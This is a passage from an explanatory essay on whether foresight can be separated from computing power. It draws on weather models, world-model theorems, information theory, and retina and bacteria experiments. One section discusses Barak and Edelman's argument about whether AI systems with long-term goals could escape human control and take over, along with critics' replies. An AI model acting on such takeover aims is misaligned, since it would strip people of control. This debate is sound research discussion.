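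Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Under this rule, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Some of the original improvement was probably a real correction, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. They now doubt their earlier view that the 30-day result is evidence for a longer limit. Another reason for doubt is that small errors grow slowly in learned models, which would exaggerate how long a better starting state helps.

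Even if the longer limit is real, reaching it would take better information about the present. Chaos therefore shows that computing power is not enough for foresight, but it gives little support to the idea that foresight is a separate capacity. The second test of separation requires systems that had the information to look ahead and still failed, but past the horizon that information is missing, and no capacity of the forecaster can make up for it.

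### An AI engineer and an AI chief executive

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman extended this reasoning from the weather to strategy. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, they argued against the fear that AI systems with long-term goals will escape human control and outmanoeuvre everyone. They accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields, but claim that superior information processing brings diminishing returns as the time horizon lengthens.

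On their account, the error of any forecast rises with its range until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. Sophisticated methods are much more accurate than the rule of thumb before that point, but no better after it. Companies and countries contain many people who are hard to predict and who react to one another, so the error levels off well before the end of a ten-year plan. An AI engineer would then be much more useful than an AI chief executive, because others can test a bridge design before anyone builds it but can test a company's strategy only by carrying it out.

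Barak and Edelman compare this AI executive with a person who has AI engineers and advisers, not with an unaided person. The person can therefore get most of the same short-range skill from those AIs. Humans would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals were much more powerful than a person with this help.

Barak and Edelman support the argument with test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. On average, chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, members of parliament about 0.7, and doctors 1.2. The doctors earned a third as much as the executives. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

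This is weak evidence, because boards also want experience, ambition and an ability to persuade, and someone strong in all of these will rarely have the highest test score too. Selecting for several traits lowers the average on each, even if each one helps at every level. In the same data, scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations for firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 for the middle group and 0.85 for the largest. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that more of this ability soon stops mattering. The whole human range may also be narrow compared with the difference between a person and a future machine.

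Their other argument concerns training. Suppose a system learns by trial and error, receives a reward only after the last step, and has a 1% chance of reaching a dead end at each step. About 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. The learning signal shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows, and outside games the system usually can't return to an earlier position and try again.

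### Success without long-range prediction

Critics of the essay mostly accept that long-range prediction is hard. They doubt that long-range success depends on it.

Small advantages in short-range forecasting can add up. Suppose a firm makes slightly better decisions than a rival of the same size and so grows 0.2% faster each week. After ten years it is 2.8 times as large, without ever having forecast more than a week ahead. In a contest, seeing slightly further ahead than the opponent can be enough to win everything, as when only one army knows tomorrow's weather.

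An agent can also base its plans on what is predictable. A system that is chaotic in one part can still be predictable in others. People age at a known rate, loans fall due on known dates, and the sun will keep shining for billions of years. Money, knowledge and equipment are useful in almost any future, so an agent can accumulate them without knowing which future will come. It can even make its surroundings more predictable. A farmer who can't forecast the rain two summers from now can build a reservoir and know roughly how much water there will be.

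An agent can hedge and correct where prediction fails. A ship's captain can make a 30-day crossing without a 30-day forecast, given a fresh forecast every day, enough fuel for a detour and a choice of harbours. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can keep it up for minutes by correcting each small tilt, even though they can't predict where it will be in ten seconds.

These replies show convincingly that extra computing power can bring more success, but not that it extends foresight much further. Balancing the broom is mostly reaction, and the faster the person corrects, the less they need to foresee. Extra computing power would help the captain and the broom-balancer at ranges where it still improves predictions. They would achieve more over the long run, but they would be no better at predicting next month.

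A defender of Barak and Edelman can add that simple rules capture most of what is predictable in the long run. Deciding to build a reservoir doesn't take great intelligence, and the engineering is short-range work that a person with AI tools could also do. The same goes for the weekly 0.2%, if both firms use equally good AI for their weekly decisions. The critics' best answer is that people often can't turn a long-range aim into short-range tasks that a tool can carry out safely. "Keep attackers out of our network" sounds like one task, but a specification that covers only the software leaves the network open to an attack through the hardware. If such gaps are common, an AI that understands the long-range aim itself has an advantage over the person with tools. How common they are depends on how well people can give instructions, which is outside the scope of chaos theory.

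### How close are people to the limit?

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, considers an earlier version of the argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher. Lawrence wrote that "further computational power doesn't help you" when you look too far ahead, "because uncertainty dominates". Sotala agrees that prediction has real limits, and adds that predicting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements. But the existence of limits doesn't imply that people are anywhere near them.

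He gives reasons to think they are not. According to research on expert decisions, people's mental simulations handle only about three causes and six steps. One economist used three causes (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to simulate how Poland would change after it gave up socialism, and his forecasts were fairly accurate. Less expert colleagues named two causes and did not simulate the change. If one more cause makes that much difference, a machine that can handle hundreds might predict considerably further ahead without exponentially more computation. Results from forecasting tournaments also support this view, since the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

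The limit also depends on the forecaster's tools. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a theory they could use to decide what to measure. Even an event that nobody could foresee may have foreseeable consequences. Few people expected the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on 12 September a good forecaster could have judged whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

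In the Polish case, the economist expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, apparently because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. Sotala suggests adding the government's caution to the next model, but Poland's transition happened only once. He stresses that expertise develops only with good feedback, which weather forecasters get every day and intelligence analysts may never get. Someone who makes ten-year plans sees about four results in a career. More computing power doesn't make those results arrive sooner, though it can substitute for experience when a simulator is accurate enough, as in chess.

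Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction would hardly restrict what AI could do. That is plausible for problems with many relevant causes and frequent feedback. His evidence shows that long-range strategy could be improved, but not how much of that improvement could come from computing power.

### The arguments after 2022

The part of Barak and Edelman's essay about prediction has held up well. Learned weather models outperform conventional ones at ranges of days to two weeks, where Barak and Edelman expect better methods to help, but the hindcast results at a month remain in doubt. Even within two weeks, the recent advance came from a new method and a lot of prior computation, and the models use less computing power at run time.

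The weather results also support Sotala's warning against assuming that people have reached the limit. One earlier estimate held that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10^30 years of records, but the learned models needed about 40. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, whereas a neural network learns general patterns and can apply what it learns from storms in one region to storms in another. Confident claims about where the limit lies in business or politics could also be wrong, since people understand those fields much less well than the atmosphere.

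The argument about training is much weaker now than in 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train language models on mathematics and programming, often with a single reward at the end of a long chain of reasoning. The exponential decay remains, but its rate depends on how often the system makes a fatal mistake, and a model that has already learned from human text makes far fewer. If the chance of a fatal mistake falls from 1% per step to 0.01%, 90% of attempts get through 1,000 steps. In this case, more prior computation has lengthened the horizon over which a system can learn.

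Barak and Edelman predicted that AI would succeed at short-term tasks, and most of these tasks count as short-term in their sense because a program can check the answers. Their central claim, that an AI in charge of long-range strategy would have little advantage over a person with AI advisers, remains untested. A fair test would compare many pairs of similar firms, one led by an AI and the other by a person with AI advisers. It would need years of results, because over a few quarters luck could easily outweigh any difference in strategy.

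## Do far-sighted agents need knowledge that short-sighted agents can do without?

Weather forecasts too far ahead fail for lack of information, however fast the computer. Agents can lack information in more stable environments too, so the question is how much they must know about their environment to pursue distant goals. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that an agent needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model and the agent can simply keep sensing and acting. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) responded in *General agents contain world models* with a proof that any agent able to pursue many long sequences of goals must contain a world model. They define a world model as information sufficient to predict, within some margin of error, what follows from each action in each state.

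### Goals of depth n

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. An action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a probability P that never changes. Someone gives the agent a goal, and its policy determines what it does.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either in the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, whose depth n is the number of goals in it. Depth counts goals rather than time steps, so "eventually reach the kitchen" has a depth of one even if it takes a thousand steps. Goals can also be alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps that all have to succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose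 well, the robot has to compare its chance of repairing the machine with its chance of finding an engineer.

The agent may make mistakes. It has a failure rate of d if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent. At d = 0.9, it only has to succeed a tenth as often.

### Bets that reveal probabilities

Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P on each push. Someone offers it two alternative goals, which are to press a red button and then get at most k openings in 25 pushes, or to press a blue button and then get more than k openings in 25 pushes. The first press commits the robot to one goal, so it is a bet on how often the door will open.

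Blue is the better bet when k is 0, unless the door hardly ever opens, and red always wins when k is 25. As k rises, a flawless robot switches from blue to red at the median number of openings. If the door opens 60% of the time, the robot switches at k = 15, and 15/25 is 0.6. An observer can therefore work out P from the robot's button presses alone, and can do the same for every action in every state.

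A less reliable robot has a less exact switching point. With a failure rate of 0.3, it may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 70% of the better bet's. It could then switch at 14, 15 or 16, which would put the observer's estimate between 0.56 and 0.64.

Each push takes two goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result. The button adds another, so 25 pushes make a depth of 51. Theorem 1 limits the error of the recovered probability for any depth above 1:

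error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5, a flawless agent at depth 51 has an error of at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent with d = 0.9 has the same limit at depth 501, since √(0.5/(500 × 0.1)) = 0.1. So an agent that usually fails must still contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. The formula's limit is higher than necessary for flawless agents. The median number of openings is always within one of the mean, so 25 pushes are enough to determine P to within 1/25, or 0.04.

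The limit also depends on P. If P is 0 or 1, the error is zero, so even a very poor agent has to distinguish the impossible from the certain. But if P is 0.01, a flawless agent at depth 51 can be wrong by about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so it may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. Rare events are often the ones people most want to foresee.

The theorem applies only to agents that can pursue many goals. An agent with a single distant goal may need very little information. Examples are the timer set to 5:00, the *E. coli* that prepares for maltose, and an agent that already has the route to the hidden reward in Kearns and colleagues' tree. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may have acquired world models because they had to succeed at varied tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure would have killed them.

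### What a short-sighted agent can leave out

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. This could have been a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues separately examined myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next step. They proved in Theorem 2 that even a perfect myopic policy leaves every value from 0 to 1 possible for any single transition probability.

A myopic robot that wants the door open needs to know only whether pushing works better than kicking. If it pushes, an observer can conclude only that pushing works at least as well as kicking. The success rates could be 90% and 10%, 2% and 1%, or equal. The robot that bets on 25 pushes needs to know how often pushing works.

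A myopic agent therefore still needs knowledge, but only of which action is best for each target. Storing even that could take a lot of memory. With 20 states there are about a million sets of target states, so a plain table of the best action for each set and starting state would have about 21 million entries. A table of all the transition probabilities for five actions would have only 2,000. A designer might therefore give a myopic agent a world model to save memory, although the agent could do without one.

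### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each length of training. They then recovered the probabilities from the agents' choices between goals of various depths. These were some of the average errors:

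| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the condition of Theorem 1. The procedure still recovered accurate probabilities from agents that did well on average. Agents with more training could handle goals of greater depth, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that depth, as in the formula.

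For a given agent, however, the error hardly fell beyond depth 50. The remaining error probably came from the agent's limited knowledge. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a one-in-five chance based on 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

Each of these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, although the recovery procedure had access only to the agent's choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure works. It doesn't independently test the more surprising claim that agents trained without a model acquire one anyway, so the evidence for that claim is the proof.

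### Coin tosses and blindfolds

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent never acts at random. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act at random, but only for failure rates below one half. The limits on the error are also looser. At depth 51, with P = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the error can be as large as 0.28, compared with 0.13 for an agent that never randomises. The result for d = 0.9 therefore depends on the agent being unable to randomise, which forces it to recognise options that are almost certain to fail.

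Cifuentes also showed that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the robot would rather bet on the door sticking seven times in a row than on its opening once, but would rather bet on its opening once than on its sticking eight times in a row. If the robot is flawless, P must lie between about 0.19 and 0.20. With bets of this kind, the error for an agent that never randomises shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than the square-root rate in Theorem 1.

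The other extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. It holds even when all states look the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is, because the goals have no deadline and refer to the true states. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will sooner or later push the door 25 times, and the only decision that matters is which button it presses first. Cifuentes points out that it could achieve the goal without noticing. The result might be false if there were a penalty for taking too long. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, a perfect agent might not need the probabilities at all.

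The blindfolded robot also shows that the foresight in the proofs requires an agent to predict how often something will happen and commit itself in advance, but not to plan a route.

### When the rules change

In all these results, P never changes. If the door's hinges rust, a robot with a perfect model of the door before it rusted is no better off than the heating controller that kept dividing by 3 after its boiler had aged. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent needs a causal model to cope with changes of this kind. A causal model specifies which things affect which others, and how.

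Suppose a householder checks an outdoor thermometer each evening before deciding whether to wrap the pipes. Low readings and frosts occur together, so the records alone can't show which causes the other. While nothing changes, the decision is the same either way. Then a neighbour installs a lamp that warms the thermometer. A householder who knows that frost lowers the reading will now ignore the thermometer, but one who believes that low readings cause frosts will think the lamp has made the pipes safe.

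Richens and Everitt considered changes that alter one variable independently of the others, such as fixing its value or shifting it by a constant, and random mixtures of such changes. If an agent makes the best decision under all of them, its decisions determine the full causal model of whatever affects the result in almost every environment. As with the bets on the door, they vary the proportions of a mixture until the agent's decision switches, and calculate the model from the switching points. An agent that does slightly worse than the best has an approximate model, with an error proportional to the agent's loss. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after a change.

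Coping with new rules therefore takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent that adapts to changes in the environment has to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing this, because transition probabilities are usually consistent with either direction of causation.

The 2024 proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as wrapping the pipes, which does not change the weather. It therefore excludes most planning, where each action changes what the agent faces next, though *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites later work that extends the result to such actions. The proof also concerns how well an agent decides under each change, not whether it could have anticipated the change.

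To foresee a change in the rules, an agent needs information about how rules change. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) proposes a model that contains several sets of causal rules and the hidden conditions that switch between them. The agent learns these by experimenting, and the researchers tested it on a robot arm and on artificial tasks. The planner in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* tracks probabilities for both the current state and the rules in force. A heating controller of this type might assign a 70% probability to the boiler being sound and 30% to it being worn, and revise both each morning.

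If rules change in a regular way, one can treat the change as part of the state. The boiler's wear then becomes one more variable, and the rule for how it wears stays fixed. Theorem 1 requires that the agent be able to return to every earlier state, so it still would not apply unless someone could replace the worn boiler.

### The good regulator theorem

The claim that control requires a model has a famous predecessor in cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. Each event and the response to it together produce an outcome, and regulation is successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible, measured by entropy.

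Suppose a regulator does not always respond to the same event in the same way, and the outcomes differ. It could make the outcomes less varied by favouring one response, so it is not the best possible regulator. The best regulator therefore always gets the same outcome from the same event, most simply by giving each event one fixed response. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system.

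That is a very weak sense of "model". Someone can keep the light in a room constant by leaving the shutters closed day and night. This response is the same in all weather, so by this definition the closed shutters are a model of the weather. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but described these as unnecessarily complex.

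Later researchers have tried to repair the idea. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) offers a version in which every good regulator has a model, but the model can be trivial, and an observer may attribute it to the regulator. Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must build an internal model, because its information has to pass through a bottleneck. Theorem 1 avoids the problem of the shutters in another way. The observer recovers probabilities that predict what will happen next, and an agent that always did the same thing would fail at most of its goals.

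Conant and Ashby's paper is more useful for its distinction between feedback and feedforward, which they called error-controlled and cause-controlled regulation. A cow uses both. Through feedback, a centre in its brain raises heat production after its blood has cooled. Through feedforward, its skin senses icy air and the temperature in its brain rises without falling first. Only cause-controlled regulation can in principle eliminate all variation. They also wrote that a system whose behaviour changes over time needs a model that changes with it.

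### Knowledge and computing power

These theorems connect foresight with information, and none of them involves the agent's speed or the number of operations it performs. Information takes up memory, but not always very much. For the environment in the experiment, a list of each action's possible outcomes, with probabilities accurate to 0.1, would take roughly 3,000 bits, or less than half a kilobyte. Describing a realistic environment could take vastly more, unless a short rule generates all its probabilities.

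The theorems also do not establish how much computation it takes to acquire the information. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. The difficulty of learning that model depends on the environment and on what the agent starts with. A designer could type in the 3,000 bits, while an agent that learns from experience needs about four times as many observations to halve its error.

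An agent that has the information may still be unable to use it. The rules of chess are an exact and complete world model, and they fit on a page. A beginner who has learned them can say what position follows from any move, but cannot work out the best move six plies deep without search or training. The bets on the door take far less computation, because an agent that knows P can settle each one with a short sum. So versatile foresight requires knowledge, but how much computing power it also requires depends on the problem.

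An agent can contain a world model without using it to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the information is present in the policy. If an agent had stored the right response to every goal during training, an observer could still recover the probabilities from its choices, even if the agent never used them to simulate anything. Researchers have to examine a network's internal workings to find out whether it plans, and they have reported signs of planning in some networks trained without an explicit model.

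The theorems suggest how agents could pass the third test of separation, which looks for differences in anticipation at equal computing power. Suppose two networks of the same size are trained on the same budget, one on next-step goals and the other on long sequences of goals. If both become perfect at their own goals, only the second must contain the transition probabilities. Any difference in foresight would then come from what their goals required them to learn. But the theorems do not guarantee that the second network could learn its task within those limits, so only an experiment could show whether agents can pass the test.

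## Can anticipation be measured in bits, apart from computation?

With information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, one can calculate how predictable a signal is without knowing anything about the system that predicts it. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

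A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. An event that happens nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can make a good guess. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other, and it is zero if they are independent.

*Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) defines predictive information as the mutual information between a signal's past and its future, which is the number of bits the past carries about the future.

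### A signal that flips

Suppose a signal is either on or off, and flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Someone who has never looked at it has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next step. Someone who knows it is on now gives it a 90% chance of staying on, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The present state therefore provides 0.53 bits of information about the next step. The probability that the signal will be in the same state k steps from now is (1 + 0.8^k)/2. For the fifth step that is 66%, so the present state provides only 0.08 bits about that step.

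A longer record of the signal would not improve the prediction, because the next state depends only on the present one. More computation would not help either, because of a theorem called the data processing inequality: no calculation on data can increase the information they carry about something else. Always guessing that the signal will stay the same is right 90% of the time, and a supercomputer that studied the signal for a year would be no more accurate.

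This assumes that the observer knows how often the signal flips. An observer who has to learn this can predict better with a longer record, and Bialek and colleagues classify signals by how much a longer record helps. They simulated three chains of a billion spins, which are units that point up or down and influence one another. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. Only the last spin helped predict the next one, so the predictive information stayed constant regardless of the record's length. In the second chain, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. A longer record gave a better estimate of the current strength, and the predictive information grew with the logarithm of the record's length. In general, each unknown parameter adds half a bit every time the record doubles in length. In the third chain, distant spins also influenced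 one another, so there were always more weak influences to discover, and the predictive information grew as a power of the record's length.

The second chain is a non-stationary environment. Its past carries more bits about its future than the first chain's does, but that does not make it easier to predict. The extra bits are about the rule, which an observer of the first chain could have known from the start.

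Predictive information is a property of the signal, and a system that receives the signal may capture all or none of that information. *Measuring complexity* (2019) similarly distinguishes quantifying how predictable something is from predicting it, which requires a model. Measuring how much predictive information a system captures requires calculating the mutual information between its internal state and the signal's future.

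Like a forecast, this information does not always lead to anticipation. A thermometer reading carries many bits about the temperature a minute from now, because a cold room will still be cold then. But a thermostat that uses this reading only reacts to the current temperature.

### Remembering what matters

Most of a long record is useless for prediction. In all three chains, the predictive information grew more slowly than the record itself, so the useful fraction kept shrinking. A system with limited memory therefore has to choose what to keep. The information bottleneck, a method that Tishby, Fernando Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, identifies the best choice. If Z is what the system remembers, the method looks for the Z that maximises

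I(Z; future) − γ · I(Z; past)

Here I is mutual information and γ is the penalty on each remembered bit. Varying γ gives a curve of the maximum number of predictive bits any system can have for a given number of remembered bits.

For the on-off signal, a device that stores the present state holds 1 bit of information about the past and 0.53 bits about the next step. A device that stores the state from four steps ago also holds 1 bit about the past, but only 0.08 bits about the next step, because that step comes five steps after the stored state. With the same memory, the first device holds nearly seven times as much information about the next step. Storing both the present state and the one before it takes 1.47 bits of memory and adds nothing to the 0.53. A device that stores the present state but records it incorrectly one time in ten holds 0.53 bits about the past and 0.32 bits about the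 next step.

Computational mechanics, a field that the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young started in 1989, deals with how much memory the best possible prediction requires. If two pasts lead to the same forecast, a predictor need not distinguish them, so researchers group all pasts with the same forecast into a single causal state. The entropy of the causal states, called the statistical complexity of the process, is the least memory a system needs to predict as well as the whole past allows. Excess entropy is their name for the predictive information between the entire past and the entire future.

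The statistical complexity is never smaller than the excess entropy and can be far larger. For the on-off signal, the statistical complexity is 1 bit and the excess entropy is 0.53 bits. If the signal flipped with probability 0.49, a predictor would still have to store a full bit, but that bit would provide only 0.0003 bits of information about the future. At 0.5, both states lead to the same forecast, so no memory is needed and both quantities are zero.

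Memory is part of computing power, so foresight cannot be completely independent of computing power. A system with 10 bits of information about the future needs at least 10 bits of memory to hold them. But more memory does not guarantee more foresight, because a system can fill any amount of memory with information that is useless for prediction.

### The energy cost of useless memory

Useless memory can also waste energy. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered a system at constant temperature, such as a molecule in a cell, that responds to a changing signal. Each time the signal changes, it does work on the system, and the system then settles towards a new state. At any moment, the system's state carries some bits about the signal's current value (its memory) and some about the signal's next value (its predictive power). Still and colleagues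 proved that the average work lost as the signal changes is

lost work = kT ln 2 × (memory − predictive power)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. They call the difference in the brackets "nostalgia".

The device that stores the present state of the on-off signal has a nostalgia of 0.47 bits. At room temperature, it would lose about 8 thousandths of an electronvolt each time the signal advanced a step. A molecule of ATP, the fuel of living cells, releases about 60 times as much. Computer chips lose so much more energy in each operation that nostalgia hardly matters for them, but it could matter for molecular machines, some of which are close to 100% efficient.

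The system also loses energy while it settles, so total nostalgia is only a lower limit on the total loss. *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (Quenneville and Sivak, 2018) found that, in simple models, nostalgia accounts for all of the loss when the signal changes extremely slowly. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) points out that the proof also assumes that the system's free energy falls as it settles. The system must not influence the signal either, which rules out a swimming bacterium because its movements change what it senses.

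A system can save energy without foresight by ignoring the signal, since it then has no memory of the signal and therefore no nostalgia. The theorem applies to systems that need a memory for some other reason. If two such systems store the same amount of information about the signal, the one whose memory predicts more loses less energy as the signal changes.

### A salamander's retina

In *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013), Palmer, Marre and colleagues measured how close the cells of a salamander retina come to the bottleneck limit. They placed a piece of retina on a grid of 252 electrodes and recorded from up to 53 ganglion cells, which send the eye's signals to the brain. They showed the retina a dark bar that moved with some inertia but also received random kicks, so its path was only partly predictable. Because the researchers had written the rule for the bar's motion,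 they could calculate the limit exactly.

The calculation showed how much it matters which information about the past a system has. With 0.42 bits about the bar's past, a system can have 0.40 bits about the bar's position and velocity a sixtieth of a second later if it uses those bits mainly to specify position, but only 0.18 if it uses them mainly for velocity.

To find out what the cells signalled about the future, Palmer and colleagues prepared 30 futures, each preceded by 100 different pasts. If the cells fire differently before different futures, whatever the past, their firing carries information about the future. One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits of information about the past. A group with that much information about the past could carry at most 0.097 bits about the future, and this group carried a fraction 0.98 ± 0.39 of that maximum.

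An error that large is consistent with both a perfect predictor and one that reaches only 60% of the limit. Palmer and colleagues found a group close to the limit for each of the 53 cells, which is more impressive than a single case. But they searched many groups to find these, and measurement error may have inflated some of the high scores.

The researchers also examined how much processing using this information would take. For groups of four cells, they calculated how much of the cells' information about their own next activity one further neuron could preserve if it could only fire or stay silent. They tried all 65,536 possible rules for that neuron. On average the best rule kept 82% of the predictive information, and a rule that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold did almost as well. The brain could therefore extract most of these bits with a single weighted sum. This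 is good prediction with little run-time computation (the first test of separation), although evolution and development had to build the retina first.

The predictability came from the scene, not the retina. When Palmer and colleagues showed a film of swimming fish, the activity of nine retinal cells predicted the same cells' later activity for hundreds of milliseconds. With a randomly flickering checkerboard, the prediction failed within a few frames. These results don't show anticipation in the full sense, because the retina was isolated in a dish and could not guide a salamander's movements.

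### Bacteria that climb a gradient

Researchers can measure information and behaviour together in bacteria. *E. coli* swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, it tends to swim longer before tumbling, so it gradually drifts towards the source. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) derived the fastest drift a cell can achieve at a given information rate. This maximum speed is proportional to the square root of the information rate, so doubling it requires four times the rate.

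They measured that rate in cells fixed to a glass surface, changing the concentration in small steps and recording the activity of an enzyme near the start of the signalling pathway. They then tracked free cells in gradients of varying steepness. Where the concentration rose by about a fifth per millimetre, a cell received roughly 0.009 bits a second, or one bit in nearly two minutes. It would have needed about one bit a second to detect before each tumble whether it was heading the right way. The cells still drifted up the gradient at about 4% of their swimming speed. Across the gradients, the cells reached 66 ± 5% of the fastest drift possible with the information they received.

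*E. coli* is much worse at gathering information than at using it. In later experiments, reported in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) found that the cells encode about a hundredth of the information that the arrival of molecules at their surface would allow. Most of the rest is lost to noise in the cell's signalling.

These experiments measured information about how the concentration is changing now. That information is useful to the cell only because a cell heading up the gradient will probably still be doing so a moment later. Pieter Rein ten Wolde's group in Amsterdam calculated the information about the future directly. In *Trade-offs between cost and information in cellular prediction*, Tjalma, Galstyan and colleagues (2023) modelled cells with a fixed number of protein molecules for sensing, and worked out how to divide them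 to predict best.

Their simplest signal resembles the on-off signal, in that its present value contains everything the past can reveal about its future. A cell that copied the latest value instantly could therefore reach the bottleneck limit, but the energy required grows without limit as copying gets faster. A cell also gets more readings from each receptor if it averages over some time, although the older readings predict less. With fixed resources, the best cell therefore uses slightly outdated information. A cell that used the same proteins to remember as much of the past as possible would predict worse.

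For a swimming cell, the useful prediction is whether the concentration is about to rise or fall. Tjalma and colleagues found that the concentration's current rate of change is the best predictor if the cell may encounter a wide range of concentrations. *E. coli* estimates that rate by comparing the concentration now with a record of the recent past. Comparing over a very short interval would predict best if there were no noise, but the difference would be too small to distinguish from the noise. With more proteins, the cell could shorten the interval and predict better.

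In this model, two cells with equal resources can predict unequally well if they use them differently, as the third test of separation requires. But more resources also allow better prediction, up to the limit set by the signal. These results are calculations for idealised signals, and nobody has measured how many bits of information living *E. coli* cells have about future concentrations.

### Predictable in principle

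All these measures count a bit as available even if no one could ever extract it. This matters little for the on-off signal but a great deal for a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random seed into a long string of bits that looks random.

Suppose a deterministic program expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits. The whole string then has only 128 bits of entropy. Once an observer who knows the program has seen a few hundred bits of output, almost certainly only one seed fits them, and that seed determines every later bit. By Shannon's measure, the past now provides a full bit of information about the next bit, compared with 0.53 bits for the on-off signal. But there are about 3 × 10^38 possible seeds, and a machine that tested a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

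With a good generator, no fast program can find a shortcut. A program is fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some power of the seed's length. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that if no fast program can tell the output from real coin tosses, none can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues express the same fact in terms of entropy. For an observer restricted to fast programs, a million bits of output have an entropy of nearly a million bits instead of 128.

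By the data processing inequality, computation cannot raise the number of bits available to an agent, but it can raise the number the agent can use from zero to the maximum. A less extreme example is a chess beginner who knows the rules but cannot find the best move. Because an agent needs bits it can use, the inequality does not show that anticipation can be measured apart from computation.

Nobody has proved that good pseudorandom generators exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. If they do, foresight can require more computation than anyone will ever have. That wouldn't mean that foresight usually rises with computing power. For predicting a generator's output on any computer people could build, knowing the 128-bit seed matters more than speed. A machine a thousand times faster still has to guess the next bit, while someone who has the seed can predict the whole string on a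 phone.

The faster machine has all the data it needs, but it fails because it needs more computation than anyone can supply. Its failure is therefore not evidence for a separate capacity for foresight either, although it resembles the second test's case of much computing power with poor anticipation. Forecasting the weather beyond two weeks is different, because the forecaster lacks information about the present.

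### Measures for limited observers

Researchers have since developed measures that include the observer's limits. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of all the prediction methods that an observer is able to use. They score each method by its average surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. H_V(Y) is the lowest score that any method in V can achieve for an outcome Y without data, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest with data X. The V-information from X to Y is the improvement:

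I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

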